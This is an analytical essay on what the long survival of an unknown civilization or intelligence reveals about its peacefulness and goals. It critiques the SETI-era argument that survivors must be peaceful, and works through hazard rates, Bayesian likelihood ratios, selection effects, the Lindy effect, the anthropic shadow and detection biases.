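# What Survival Alone Reveals About an Unknown Intelligence

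## The argument that whatever has survived must be peaceful

The argument from survival is that an unknown civilization must be peaceful if it is old and technologically powerful, because an aggressive one would have destroyed itself. Astronomers interested in SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, developed the argument between the 1960s and the 1980s, and it has since spread into fiction and popular opinion. The broader question is what we could infer about a non-human intelligence's goals, beliefs, sociability and peacefulness if we knew only that it had lasted and had not destroyed itself.

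The description gives little detail about the intelligence. Natural selection might have shaped it, or some earlier intelligence might have built it. Its values and structure are unknown. A government, a market or a shared nervous system might coordinate its parts, or they might not be coordinated at all. It could be a federation of ten billion members or a single being a million years old, and a single being has no fellows with whom to make peace or war.

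### Terms

Persistence means continuing to exist as the same system over time, whatever the cause. A granite boulder and a monastic order both persist, for quite different reasons. Self-destruction is the end of an agent or civilization through its own acts or technology, such as a species killing itself off in a nuclear war. A species that dies when a nearby gamma-ray burst sterilizes its planet stops persisting without destroying itself.

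A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to another goal. For someone who plays the piano because they love it, playing is a final goal and buying sheet music is an instrumental one. Staying in existence could be a final goal, an instrumental goal, or not a goal at all.

Sociability is a disposition to live and cooperate with other agents. It does not imply kindness to outsiders. Wolves, for example, hunt and raise their young together but also kill wolves from other packs. Internal peace is the absence of destructive conflict among the members of a civilization, and external peace is the absence of aggression by a civilization towards outsiders. Either can exist without the other. Britain in the later nineteenth century was largely at peace at home while it fought colonial wars on several continents, and a country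 in a civil war may attack no neighbour.

### How the argument arose

The argument grew out of attempts to estimate how many civilizations exist in the Galaxy at any one time. Astronomers use an equation due to Frank Drake, which multiplies the number of stars by a series of fractions. The last fraction depends on how long a technical civilization lasts. In *Cosmos* (1980), Sagan used an example to show how much this fraction affects the estimate. He supposed that technical civilizations have arisen at some time on about a billion planets in the Milky Way. About ten exist now if they typically destroy themselves within decades, but about ten million do if one in a hundred survives what he called technological adolescence.

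The American astronomer Carl Sagan and the Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovskii had already described two alternatives in *Intelligent Life in the Universe* (1966), in a passage reproduced in daviddarling.info's *hazards to extraterrestrial civilizations*. A civilization may destroy itself within a hundred years of becoming able to communicate between the stars, or it may learn to live with itself soon after gaining that ability. Once past the hundred-year mark, it is unlikely to destroy itself, and its lifetime may be comparable to that of a star, far more than a hundred million years. Shklovskii and Sagan called these alternatives extreme, so a civilization could fall between them, for example by lasting ten thousand years and then destroying itself. They also wrote only of a civilization learning to live with itself, not with strangers.

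*Galactic Civilizations* (Newman and Sagan, 1978), a preprint that *Icarus* published in revised form in 1981, does discuss war between civilizations. William Newman and Sagan modeled colonization as diffusion, like the spread of an animal population, and found it very slow. They thought young civilizations, well under a million years old, might hold tens or even hundreds of thousands of worlds. But they considered a Galactic Empire implausible because there are "simply too many worlds to conquer", and they thought old civilizations were unlikely to be colonial powers at all.

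They then estimated how often two such empires would meet. The chance rises with the fourth power of the typical lifetime. Three of those powers come from the volume of an empire, whose radius grows in proportion to its age, and the fourth comes from longer-lived civilizations being more numerous at any one time. Contact becomes common at a lifetime of about ten million years. At one million years, only one civilization in ten thousand is in contact with another, and at a hundred thousand years it is one in a hundred million, which in practice means none. They therefore remarked that if civilizations outgrow warfare in their first hundred thousand years or so, there are never any interstellar wars. Distance keeps the young civilizations apart, but Newman and Sagan assumed that the old ones had outgrown war rather than inferring it from their survival.

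In *Cosmos* (1980), Sagan went further. He wrote that any civilization able to reach Earth would be so far ahead that humans could not resist it, so there was no point in worrying about its intentions. Its long survival, he thought, probably meant that its members had "learned to live with themselves and others". In 1966 the claim was only that survivors had learned to live with themselves, and Sagan gave no argument for adding "and others".

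In the same chapter, Sagan made a much more modest inference. He wrote that a radio message from another civilization would be a hopeful sign even before anyone decoded it, because it would prove that surviving technological adolescence is possible. This inference seems sound, since one example is enough to prove that something can happen, but the listener would learn nothing from it about the sender's character.

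The popular form of the argument comes from Sagan's novel *Contact* (1985), in which an extraterrestrial tells the heroine that "in the long run, the aggressive civilizations destroy themselves, almost always". In the version of the passage on Quotewise, a collection of quotations, the speaker adds that it is their nature and they cannot help it. Aggression here is a fixed trait of a whole civilization, which could not unlearn it or confine it to certain targets.

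In *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life*, David Brin, a science fiction writer and critic of sending messages to the stars, traces the idea to a generalization from one case. Sagan held that humanity must grow up or annihilate itself, and extended this to every species that passes through a similar phase. Brin points out that the extension was also convenient, because the silence of the sky is easier to explain if most civilizations kill themselves. Others shared Sagan's expectation that older civilizations would be kind. According to Brin, Soviet doctrine held that any advanced civilization would automatically be altruistic and socialist, and later Russian and European researchers dropped the socialism but still assumed such civilizations would be harmless.

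Lemarchand, an Argentine radio astronomer, made the argument most explicitly in *Speculations on the First Contact*, an essay from around 2000. He wrote that all civilizations that have survived technological adolescence "must have developed ethical rules", because superior technology combined with inferior morals is unstable and guarantees self-destruction within perhaps a hundred thousand to a million years. Borisenko (2026) makes the same argument in *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, maintaining that long survival requires cooperation with neighbouring worlds and that hostile civilizations are therefore a rare anomaly.

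### The argument step by step

Written out, the reasoning has three premises and two conclusions.

1. Advanced technology gives a civilization the means to destroy itself.
2. Aggressive civilizations use those means, and so destroy themselves.
3. This civilization has had advanced technology for a long time and still exists.
4. So it is peaceful within.
5. So it is peaceful towards others.

The claim that technology brings the means of self-destruction (1) is empirical, and Earth is the only planet we can check. The evidence from Earth supports it fairly well. By Lemarchand's figures, the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals reached about 25,000 megatons in the 1970s, compared with 3 megatons for all the explosives of the Second World War. Planners thought 400 megatons enough for a retaliatory strike that would destroy the enemy. Still, it is easier to wreck a civilization than to end it,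 and even Sagan, who described a full nuclear exchange in very bleak terms, expected some people to survive.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that aggressive civilizations destroy themselves (2), which nobody has observed happening to a whole planet. Lemarchand relies on the British meteorologist Lewis F. Richardson, who collected data on deadly quarrels between 1820 and 1945, from single murders to world wars, and found that quarrels become rarer in a regular mathematical pattern as the number of dead rises. Lemarchand extends this pattern to a quarrel that kills everyone. He estimates that humanity will end in less than a thousand years, which he shortens to about a hundred to allow for nuclear and biological weapons. This extrapolates far beyond the largest event in the data, which cover only 125 years of one species' history. And since the data include no peaceful civilizations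 for comparison, they cannot show that aggression determines whether a civilization survives.

The premise is also only that aggressive civilizations "almost always" destroy themselves. If they all did, and soon enough, the survival of this one would prove that it was not aggressive. If there are exceptions, its survival is only probabilistic evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often peaceful civilizations also perish. They might do so quite often. Besides war, daviddarling.info lists epidemics, the loss of the ozone layer and the unforeseen side effects of new technologies, all of which can occur without any ill will.

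The claim that a civilization has survived (3) is more than a plain observation, because it requires survival for long enough. Shklovskii and Sagan put the dangerous period at about a hundred years. Earth has not yet completed it, counting from the first nuclear weapons in 1945, so an alien astronomer who detected Earth's radio signals today would learn very little about how humans handle such weapons in the long run. A signal from an old planet may also come from a young civilization. Sagan allowed that a world might suffer a great disaster and evolve a second civilization over billions of years, in which case the signal would not show that the first had survived.

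The meaning of "peaceful" starts to change at the step to internal peace (4). At best, the premises show that the civilization has never fought a war that destroyed it. Humanity met that standard even during the two world wars. Internal peace ordinarily means the absence of destructive conflict among the members, which is a much stronger condition. A civilization could survive for a very long time without it if its wars stayed small enough or one faction always won quickly.

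Sagan also argued in *Cosmos* that no civilization can reach interstellar travel unless it limits its numbers. This inference rests on arithmetic. Newman and Sagan cite a calculation by the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner that a population growing by 2 per cent a year, even with colonists spreading at the speed of light, would within 500 years fill every habitable planet out to about 160 light-years as densely as Earth. Growth would then have to slow. An old civilization must therefore have had a low growth rate, whatever its biology or customs. But the arithmetic doesn't establish how growth stayed low. Malthus, whom they also cite, thought that war, famine and pestilence would limit population where restraint failed. So even in this favourable case, we can infer from a civilization's survival that its growth was low, but not that it stayed low by peaceful means.

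The step to external peace (5) changes the meaning again, and more drastically. The premises concern only how members of a civilization treat one another, and destroying outsiders need not endanger the civilization itself. Lemarchand at least gives a reason for the step. He thinks a civilization that has achieved harmony among its individuals, its groups and its habitat would extend the practice to all other living beings, including its galactic neighbours, and would learn from its own history to respect the will of others and not to interfere with younger societies. This is a conjecture about moral development, and he gives no example of it.

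The shift is easy to miss because, on a divided planet, peace within the species overlaps with peace toward outsiders. In *Who Speaks for Earth?*, the last episode of the television series *Cosmos*, Sagan (1980) lists hostility to outsiders, by which he means other humans, among the inherited traits that put human survival in doubt. Nations see their rivals as outsiders, even though a visitor from another star would see a war between them as internal to the species. Someone thinking of nations will readily accept that a civilization must give up hostility to outsiders to survive, but once a planet is united, the only outsiders left are on other worlds.

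### Cooper's objection

The science writer Keith Cooper raised several of these points in *SETI and Altruism* (2020), a dialogue on Centauri Dreams with Paul Gilster, who runs the site. Gilster was puzzled that people so readily accept that an extraterrestrial civilization must be altruistic or it could not have survived. He had often met this belief at his public talks, where most listeners assumed that an advanced civilization would be far better than ours. In *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011), the physicist Adrian Kent also treats the idea that advanced aliens would be too civilized for conflict as common, and he doubts it.

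As Cooper restates the argument, civilizations that are still around must have abandoned war long ago, or they would have destroyed themselves, so they must be peaceful. He says he can see the logic, "even though it's faulty". Gilster is blunter and calls the notion "facile at best". Cooper gives two counterexamples. A xenophobic civilization might be at peace with its own kind but malevolent towards life on other planets, so internal peace does not imply external peace. A planet might also be at peace only because a dictatorship has left nobody free, so even internal peace is not evidence of a good civilization.

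Cooper also objects to the word "altruism", which people who make the argument (usually, he says, astrophysicists outside their own field) confuse with being nice. In biology it means helping another to one's own disadvantage, and Cooper considers two ways such behaviour arises. Animals help relatives, who carry many of the same genes, but aliens are presumably not related to us. Animals also help those who may return the favour, but a reply from another star could take centuries or millennia, if it came at all. So even a peaceful civilization might have no reason to help strangers. It might not have a single attitude towards them either. Cooper and Gilster both doubt that a species would form one uniform culture, and Cooper imagines two competing beacons from the same planetary system, which would reveal some disagreement there.

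Gilster and Cooper differ somewhat over what to expect instead. Gilster quotes James Trefil and Michael Summers, who argue in their book *Imagined Life* that natural selection rewards outcompeting others, and that any technological species is therefore likely to be no gentler than humans. Cooper is wary of this argument too, because humans are a sample of one, a harsh planet might favour species that work together, and an intelligence that had left biology behind might have shed its evolutionary inheritance. He thinks we simply do not know. His counterexamples refute the claim that survivors must be peaceful, since one possible xenophobic survivor is enough to do so. They do not establish how common such survivors would be, and a civilization's long survival could still be some evidence that it is peaceful.

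## How strongly survival counts as evidence

How strongly a civilization's long survival suggests that it is peaceful depends on the risks that different kinds of civilization face. If we knew those risks, we could calculate the strength of the evidence.

### Hazard rates and likelihood ratios

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something still in existence comes to an end. It can change with age. A human being's hazard rises steeply in later life, whereas a radioactive atom's hazard is constant, so an atom that has lasted a billion years is no closer to decaying than a new one. If the hazard is a constant h, the chance of lasting a time T is

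exp(−hT).

At a hazard of 1 per cent per century, a civilization has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten centuries and a 37 per cent chance of lasting a hundred.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. By Bayes's theorem, we multiply the odds before the observation by the likelihood ratio to get the odds afterwards. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. Five tosses are certain to all land heads if the coin has two heads, and have a 1 in 32 chance of doing so if it is fair. The likelihood ratio is therefore 32, and five heads in a row change the odds that the coin has two heads from even to 32 to 1.

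Now take two hypotheses about a civilization, one giving it a hazard of h1 and the other a hazard of h2. Its survival for a time T multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by

exp(−(h1 − h2)T).

Only the difference between the hazards matters. If they are equal, the exponent is zero and the odds don't change, however long the civilization has lasted. Any danger that is the same under both hypotheses cancels out. For example, if asteroids and gamma-ray bursts threaten peaceful and warlike planets equally, surviving them is not evidence for either hypothesis.

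A small difference can still matter over a long enough time. A difference of 0.1 per cent per century shifts the odds by about 1 per cent over a thousand years, but by a factor of about 22,000 over a million years.

### An example with three kinds of civilization

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are only three kinds of civilization. Peaceful ones have a 1 per cent risk of destroying themselves in any century. So do aggressive but controlled ones, such as an empire that keeps firm control of its weapons. Aggressive and uncontrolled ones have a 20 per cent risk. Before learning anything about a particular civilization, we think there is a 20 per cent chance that it is peaceful, 10 per cent that it is controlled and 70 per cent that it is uncontrolled.

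We then learn that the civilization has lasted ten centuries. The chance of lasting that long is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 0.904, for a peaceful or controlled civilization, and 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.107, for an uncontrolled one. Multiplying each by its prior gives 0.181 for peaceful, 0.090 for controlled and 0.075 for uncontrolled. Dividing each result by the total, 0.346, gives new probabilities of about 52, 26 and 22 per cent. After fifty centuries, the same calculation gives about 67 per cent, 33 per cent and nearly zero.

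So survival is strong evidence against uncontrolled aggression, and in this example it makes peace much more likely. But peace stays twice as likely as controlled aggression, because the priors set that ratio and survival cannot change it. The total probability of aggression falls from 80 per cent to 48 and then to 33, where it remains however much longer the civilization lasts.

Other assumptions give quite different results. The table lists the probabilities of peaceful, controlled and uncontrolled, in that order.

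| Assumption changed | After ten centuries | After fifty centuries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52%, 26%, 22% | 67%, 33%, 0% |
| Priors of 10%, 20% and 70% | 26%, 52%, 22% | 33%, 67%, 0% |
| Uncontrolled risk of 3% per century | 23%, 11%, 66% | 36%, 18%, 46% |
| Controlled risk of 2% per century | 54%, 24%, 22% | 77%, 23%, 0% |
| Peaceful risk of 2% per century | 50%, 27%, 23% | 55%, 45%, 0% |

If we swap the priors for peace and controlled aggression, the same survival record leaves us two-thirds sure that the civilization is aggressive. If uncontrolled aggression is only moderately dangerous, a thousand years of survival hardly changes our opinion. If peaceful civilizations are at greater risk than those with controlled aggression, perhaps because they do too little to stop a lone saboteur, long survival is evidence for controlled aggression over peace. With the figures in the last row, controlled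 aggression becomes the more likely of the two after about 6,800 years.

The example also breaks down at the ages Sagan had in mind. At a constant 1 per cent per century, the chance of lasting a million years is less than 1 in 10^43. A civilization that old must have had a far lower risk, or one that fell over time. *Survival Strategies* (2008), a paper on how a population might last indefinitely, shows that any constant yearly risk, however small, eventually reduces the chance of survival to nothing, whereas a risk that keeps shrinking fast enough leaves a real chance of lasting forever. If the hazard falls by 40 per cent every year, lasting forever is as likely as lasting two and a half years at the original hazard. If a civilization had survived for a million years, we could therefore infer with great confidence that its risk had been low, but we would still need to know which kinds of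 civilization can achieve so low a risk.

### The 5,000-year estimate

Nobody knows the real priors or hazards. The press article *Scientists think advanced civilizations like ours may not last long* (Sikdar, 2026) first described 5,000 years as a statistical upper bound on the typical lifespan, but then presented it as an estimate of how long civilizations last before they collapse.

The figure comes from *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy* (Rahvar and Rouhani, 2026). Rahvar and Rouhani based it on the fact that we have detected no other civilizations, not on a study of how civilizations collapse. They used the Drake equation to work back from the number of civilizations to their average lifespan. They assumed that the Galaxy has a million Earth-like planets, each able to support life for about five billion years, and that each planet produces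 a technological civilization once. If such civilizations last L years on average, the expected number in existence at any one time is a million times L divided by five billion, or L/5,000. We know of only one, our own. For the expected number to be no more than one, L must be no more than 5,000 years.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that every suitable planet produces a civilization. If only one in a hundred does, the bound rises to 500,000 years. Rahvar and Rouhani also consider anything from a hundred thousand to ten million suitable planets plausible, and that range alone moves the bound from 50,000 years down to 500. They stress that the bound is an upper limit, not a prediction. They also allow that civilizations could last up to about 100,000 years without contradicting the silence, since two that exist at the same time might not have had time to find each other.

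*SETI's blind spot* (2026) attributes the silence to the speed of technological change. A civilization may replace its detectable technology so quickly that astronomers elsewhere have only a very brief time to notice it. The civilization may still exist long afterwards, so the silence might have nothing to do with lifespans.

Even a correct bound on the average lifespan would not give us the numbers we need, because it combines every cause of death and every kind of civilization. The three kinds in the example have an average lifespan of about 3,300 years, which satisfies the bound. Swapping the priors for peace and controlled aggression leaves that average unchanged, so we could not learn which prior was right by measuring it.

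### Sorting and luck

Even if astronomers had records of thousands of civilizations showing that the risk of self-destruction fell with age, they could not infer from this that any civilization had learned anything. Shklovskii and Sagan thought that a civilization that got through its first hundred years or so would be unlikely to destroy itself, because it would have learned to live with itself.

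Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, explain why, using released prisoners as one of their examples. The longer former prisoners have been out, the less likely they are to return to crime. This could happen without any of them gradually settling down, if there are two groups, the reformed and the incorrigible, each with a constant rate of reoffending. The incorrigible soon reoffend, so the reformed make up more and more of those who have stayed clear of crime. In Vaupel and Yashin's calculation, the two groups have constant hazards of 0.06 and 0.01 per unit of time, and 80 per cent of the population starts in the high-risk group. The hazard of the whole population falls from 0.05 to about 0.014 after 75 units of time.

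The same thing happens among the three kinds of civilization. Their average risk of self-destruction is 14.3 per cent in the first century. Among those that survive ten centuries it is about 5 per cent, and among those that survive fifty it is almost exactly 1 per cent. Every civilization in the example keeps the character it started with, so the falling average does not show that civilizations grow wiser.

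Vaupel and Yashin also describe a population whose overall hazard falls for a while even though every member's hazard rises steadily, because the frailer group dies out so fast. So a population of civilizations could appear to be getting safer while each civilization was becoming more dangerous to itself.

A civilization can also survive by luck. In Sagan's illustration, technical civilizations had arisen on about a billion planets. If 70 per cent of them were aggressive and uncontrolled, with a 20 per cent risk of destruction per century, about 75 million of these would last ten centuries and about 10,000 would last fifty. The expected number of survivors would not fall below one for about nine thousand years. The 10,000 would have survived by luck alone, since they faced the same risk as the others.

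With so many civilizations, the existence of an old one somewhere is poor evidence that long survival takes any special quality. If all billion were uncontrolled, more than 100 million would reach their thousandth year. But the size of the population doesn't affect the odds for one particular survivor. Under the original assumptions, the chance that a survivor of ten centuries is a lucky uncontrolled one is 22 per cent, whether there are a thousand civilizations or a billion. After fifty centuries, the chance is about 1 in 18,000.

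### Forecasting from age alone

A forecast of how much longer a civilization will last can be made with even less information. Suppose its hazard is constant but unknown, and every value of the hazard seemed equally likely to us beforehand, which statisticians call a flat prior. Survival for a time T counts against each possible hazard h in proportion to exp(−hT), so high hazards become much less likely. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, the probability density for h is T exp(−hT). For a given h, the chance of lasting a further time t is exp(−ht). Averaging over all the possible hazards gives

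∫ T exp(−hT) exp(−ht) dh = T/(T + t),

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. A civilization that has lasted 1,000 years thus has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and one chance in ten of lasting another 9,000.

This is a form of the Lindy effect, the tendency of things with longer pasts to have longer futures. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, derives it in much the same way, using a flat prior that stops at some maximum hazard, and finds that the forecast approaches the same formula over time. He shows that the effect doesn't require things to grow more robust as they survive shocks, which is the explanation some writers give. Our estimate of something's durability can rise while the thing itself stays the same. The effect can appear even when the hazard is rising, as long as it rises no faster than some power of time and we are uncertain enough about its size.

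Thirty years earlier, in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had reached the same formula without making any assumption about hazards. Copernicus taught astronomers not to assume that Earth has a special place, and Gott argued that we should likewise not assume that we are observing something at a special time. The present is then equally likely to fall anywhere in that thing's lifespan. There is a one in four chance that it falls in the first quarter, in which case the future will be at least three times as long as the past. The formula gives the same probability, since T/(T + 3T) = 1/4. Gott calculated a 95 per cent chance that *Homo sapiens*, at 200,000 years old, would last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

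The physicist Carlton Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts Gott's argument only for an observer who knows that a thing exists but not how old it is. Once the observer learns its age, the forecast depends on what they already believed about how long such things last. Caves gave an example in an earlier paper, also titled *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. Gott was 46.3 years old when his article appeared, so his rule gave him a one-in-three chance of living past 139, which we can reject because of what we know about human lifespans.

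Caves concludes that Gott's rule works only for things with no identifiable timescale. For the rule to hold, the probability density of the total lifespan must fall as the inverse square of its length. A flat prior over constant hazards yields this distribution. The two derivations agree because Gott's rule needs an assumption that is explicit in the hazard derivation.

Gott tested his rule on 313 world leaders who were in power on the day his article came out. In *Space Longevity*, he reports that about 94.5 per cent of them left office within the predicted 95 per cent range, assuming none still in office serves past the age of 100. Caves gives such successes little weight because the ranges are so wide. For the journal *Nature*, then 123 years old, the range was about 3 to 4,800 more years. Ord adds that a forecast can be right on average and still be poor. If we predict that everyone will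 live as long again as they already have, half of our predictions will be too high and half too low, but we will be predicting ten more years for a child of ten and ninety more for a woman of ninety.

The forecast is more defensible for an unknown civilization than for a human being, because we have no table of lifespans for civilizations. But it still assumes that the hazard could be arbitrarily close to zero. Ord notes that the Lindy effect eventually fades if the hazard cannot go below some minimum. In the example with three kinds of civilization, that minimum is 1 per cent per century, so a civilization that had lasted 50,000 years would have less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting another 50,000, whereas T/(T + t) gives it an even chance.

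The formula also has no term for the kind of thing that has survived, so it gives the same forecast for a monastery, a dictatorship and a boulder of the same age.

### Selection of peace and selection for peace

Even if peaceful civilizations are more common among survivors, peace may not be what saved them. The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection of a trait from selection for it, using the example of a child's toy. The toy holds balls of several sizes above a series of layers, each with smaller holes than the one above. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these happen to be green. There is selection of green balls, but selection for smallness, because only size affects which balls get through.

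In the three-kinds example, there is selection for a low risk of self-destruction, and equal selection of peaceful civilizations and controlled aggressive ones. Whether there is also selection for peace depends on why the peaceful civilizations have a low risk, which cannot be determined from the numbers.

Suppose that peaceful civilizations mostly arise on planets with little metal or uranium, and survive because nobody there can build powerful weapons. Peace would then be common among survivors without having saved any of them, like the green color of the balls. Survival would still be evidence of peace, since evidence requires only that the two be correlated. But if we learned that a particular survivor lived on a planet rich in uranium, its survival would no longer be evidence that it was peaceful. Lemarchand's claim that old civilizations must have developed ethical rules is a claim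 about selection for ethical rules, because he thinks they prevent the catastrophe. To support it, we would need to know what happens to otherwise similar civilizations that lack the rules, and we could not learn that from a catalogue of peaceful survivors.

### Our own survival and that of others

When we learn that another civilization has survived, we could instead have learned that it had died out. No human could ever learn that humanity had died out. Some philosophers and scientists think this makes our own survival a misleading guide to the risks we have faced.

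*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) illustrates the worry with a supervolcano. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of an enormous eruption in a given period, and a 10 per cent chance that humanity survives one. Then 50 per cent of possible histories have no eruption, 5 per cent have an eruption that humans survive, and 45 per cent have an eruption that leaves no observers. Among the histories with observers, one in eleven, or about 9 per cent, includes an eruption. Observers who relied on their historical record would therefore underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. The paper calls the region of events that we could not have observed in our past the anthropic shadow. It concludes that we should have no confidence in estimates based on the historical record for an event that would certainly kill everyone.

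Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that they left out half of the evidence. Survivors do tend to find fewer eruptions in their past than the real rate would suggest, but the survival of life for so many generations is also evidence that the rate is low, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel. When the record is long enough, the observed frequency is therefore a good guide to the real one. He compares this to seeing a coin land tails a thousand times in a row and rightly concluding that heads is very unlikely.

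To show that the impossibility of observing our own extinction is irrelevant, he imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and faces no danger of extinction. Jill could have looked at Earth and found it dead, but Jack could not. They know the same facts about Earth's history, including that both of them exist. They differ only in that one knows "I am Jack" and the other knows "I am Jill", which has no bearing on volcanoes. So if Jill should think the rate is low, Jack should too. This argument seems persuasive, but it relies on a principle about evidence of one's own identity that not all philosophers accept.

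We are in Jill's position with an unknown intelligence. Humans would presumably still be here if it had destroyed itself, so its survival is ordinary evidence and the anthropic shadow does not apply. The dispute matters more for anyone who uses human survival to estimate how dangerous technology is. Thomas defends a calculation by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who found that our species' 200,000 years of survival favour a natural extinction risk of 1 in 100 million per year over a risk of about 7 in 100,000 per year by a factor of a million. The record since the first nuclear weapons is much too short to provide such strong evidence. Even if we don't discount it for the anthropic shadow, 81 years of survival favour a self-destruction risk of 1 per cent per century over a risk of 20 per cent per century by a factor of only about 1.2.

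### How the civilization came to be noticed

How much we can learn from a civilization's survival also depends on how we found it. Thomas describes a man called David who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has ever had a fatal heart attack. He learns little or nothing about the diet from this, because he would probably have found some centenarians even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If he had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached a hundred, he would have good evidence that the diet is healthy. Similarly, astronomers who can find only old civilizations will learn little from them about the dangers young ones face.

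Searches of the sky tend to favour whatever lasts. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, find that if signals start at a steady rate over the Galaxy's history, the chance of detecting one is proportional to how long it lasts. Signals from a transmitter that operates for a million years are a thousand times as likely to be reaching us now as signals from one that operates for a thousand years. If each of the three kinds of civilization has arisen at a steady rate, and we meet one at random without knowing its age, the probability that it is peaceful rises from 20 to about 60 per cent, because peaceful and controlled civilizations last so much longer. We therefore have much of the evidence from survival before we learn how long the civilization has survived.

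This bias towards the old can disappear if short-lived signals are common enough. Balbi and Grimaldi suggest that they may be, because keeping a transmitter running takes energy. If the number of signals falls off as the cube of their duration, they calculate a 95 per cent chance that a detected signal lasts less than 20 years in total. An old signal also doesn't imply an old civilization. *SETI's blind spot* points out that a beacon running by itself for millennia may outlive its builders, who could have destroyed themselves soon after switching it on.

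The astronomer David Kipping goes further and argues that we may first notice a civilization because it is ending. *The Eschatian Hypothesis* (Kipping, 2025) proposes that the first one we detect will probably be unusually "loud", giving off an exceptionally strong signal, and may well be unstable or dying. Kipping suggests that a global nuclear war is the brightest event a civilization like ours could produce. Astronomers have often found extreme cases first. The first confirmed planets outside the solar system orbit a pulsar, the remnant of an exploded star, but only eight of the 6,052 planets known by December 2025 orbit pulsars. About a third of the stars visible to the naked eye are giants, although fewer than one star in a hundred is at that stage of its life.

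His model compares how many loud and quiet civilizations we could detect. A source that is four times as bright is visible from twice as far away, and so throughout eight times the volume of space. In general the volume grows as the brightness to the power 3/2. If civilizations as a whole spend a fraction η of their time in a loud state, the ratio of loud to quiet detections is roughly

η × (loud brightness / quiet brightness)^(3/2).

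If η is one in a million, loud civilizations make up most detections once they are more than 10,000 times as bright as quiet ones. If every civilization is loud for a millionth of its life, or about four days in 10,000 years, each needs to release only 1 per cent of its lifetime's energy in that time to be this bright. If only one civilization in ten ever becomes loud, the figure rises to about 5 per cent.

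This is a toy model, and Kipping does not show that real civilizations have such outbursts. A bright flash also need not be a catastrophe. He mentions James Elliot's suggestion, made at a SETI meeting in 1971, that humans could detonate the world's nuclear stockpile to signal other civilizations. But the model does show why we cannot treat a civilization we happen to notice as a random survivor. The likelihood ratio has to include the chance of noticing each kind of civilization.

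Suppose that uncontrolled aggressive civilizations are a hundred times as easy to detect as others, which would require them to be only about 22 times as bright. If we detect a civilization that we know is ten centuries old, the probability that it is uncontrolled rises from 22 per cent to about 97 per cent. If it is fifty centuries old, the probability is only about half a per cent, because so few uncontrolled civilizations last that long. We would have to know the civilization's age to use this evidence, and a flash that lasted four days might not reveal it.

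## Lasting without wanting to last

Many very old things have no goals. Some zircon crystals from the Jack Hills of Western Australia, for example, are about 4.4 billion years old. An old intelligence presumably has goals, but they may have little to do with why it has lasted. A civilization as a whole may have no goals at all, even if each of its members has many.

### Causes of persistence

A granite boulder lasts because ordinary weather breaks its bonds only slowly, but it cannot repair any damage it does suffer. An organism is made of much weaker material and lasts by repairing itself. Pando, a quaking aspen in Utah with about 47,000 stems growing from its roots, lasts by replacing its parts. A stem lives about 110 years on average, but new ones keep sprouting, and genetic evidence suggests the whole plant is between 12,000 and 37,000 years old.

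A Stradivarius in a museum lasts because curators control the humidity and keep visitors' hands off it. The goal behind its survival is the curators'. Other things last by chance. About 1 per cent of the uranium-235 atoms present when Earth formed are still here, and they are no different from the 99 per cent that have decayed.

A civilization could last in any of these ways. It might live on so many worlds that no single disaster reaches them all. It might replace its members as Pando replaces its stems, with no institution looking after the whole. Or an older civilization might be preserving it by quietly disarming its bombs.

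A broken alum crystal will regrow its missing corner in a saturated solution of alum, so even self-repair, which looks the most like the pursuit of a goal, doesn't show that a thing has one. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist William James suggested a better test, which is whether something tries another way when the first is blocked. Iron filings drawn towards a magnet will stay pressed against a card in their way, while Romeo will climb a wall between himself and Juliet or look for a way round it. To apply this test to an unknown intelligence, we would have to see what it does when its usual way of surviving fails, and we can't tell from its survival alone whether that has ever happened.

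### Selection by survival

Biologists normally attribute traits that aid survival to natural selection among things that reproduce. The biochemist W. Ford Doolittle and the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard argue that such traits can build up without any reproduction. Doolittle's *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia* sets out a model he first proposed in 2014. It starts with a number of things that cannot reproduce and that die out at random times. If nothing can lower their risk, the last survivors will differ from the rest only in luck. But if accidental changes sometimes make these things more durable, then the fewer that remain, the more likely each is to have undergone such a change. The first improvement also gives its owner more time to acquire a second.

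An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. A thousand civilizations each start with a 20 per cent risk of destroying themselves in any century. None is looking for a safeguard, but in every century each survivor has the same 1 per cent chance of stumbling on one that cuts its risk to 1 per cent from then on. After ten centuries about 130 civilizations remain, and a quarter of them have the safeguard. After twenty, about 42 remain, and 78 per cent have it. After fifty, about 24 remain, and practically all have it.

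Finding one safeguard also makes a civilization more likely to find another. At the start, it has only about a 4 per cent chance of finding the first before it destroys itself, but once it has, its chance of finding a second, equally rare one is about 50 per cent.

Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, call selection by survival "(almost) a tautological observation", because it amounts to noting that survivors have whatever properties enabled them to survive. They think it has real explanatory power only if the things that persist also change. In the example, the safeguards arise along the way. In the earlier example with three kinds of civilization, each civilization kept its original character, and the only change was that the dangerous ones disappeared over time. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, compares that kind of process to a stack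 of sieves like the one in Sober's toy, which sorts balls without making any of them smaller. Weathering sorts granite in the same way, dissolving the feldspar and mica and leaving the quartz, which ends up as beach sand.

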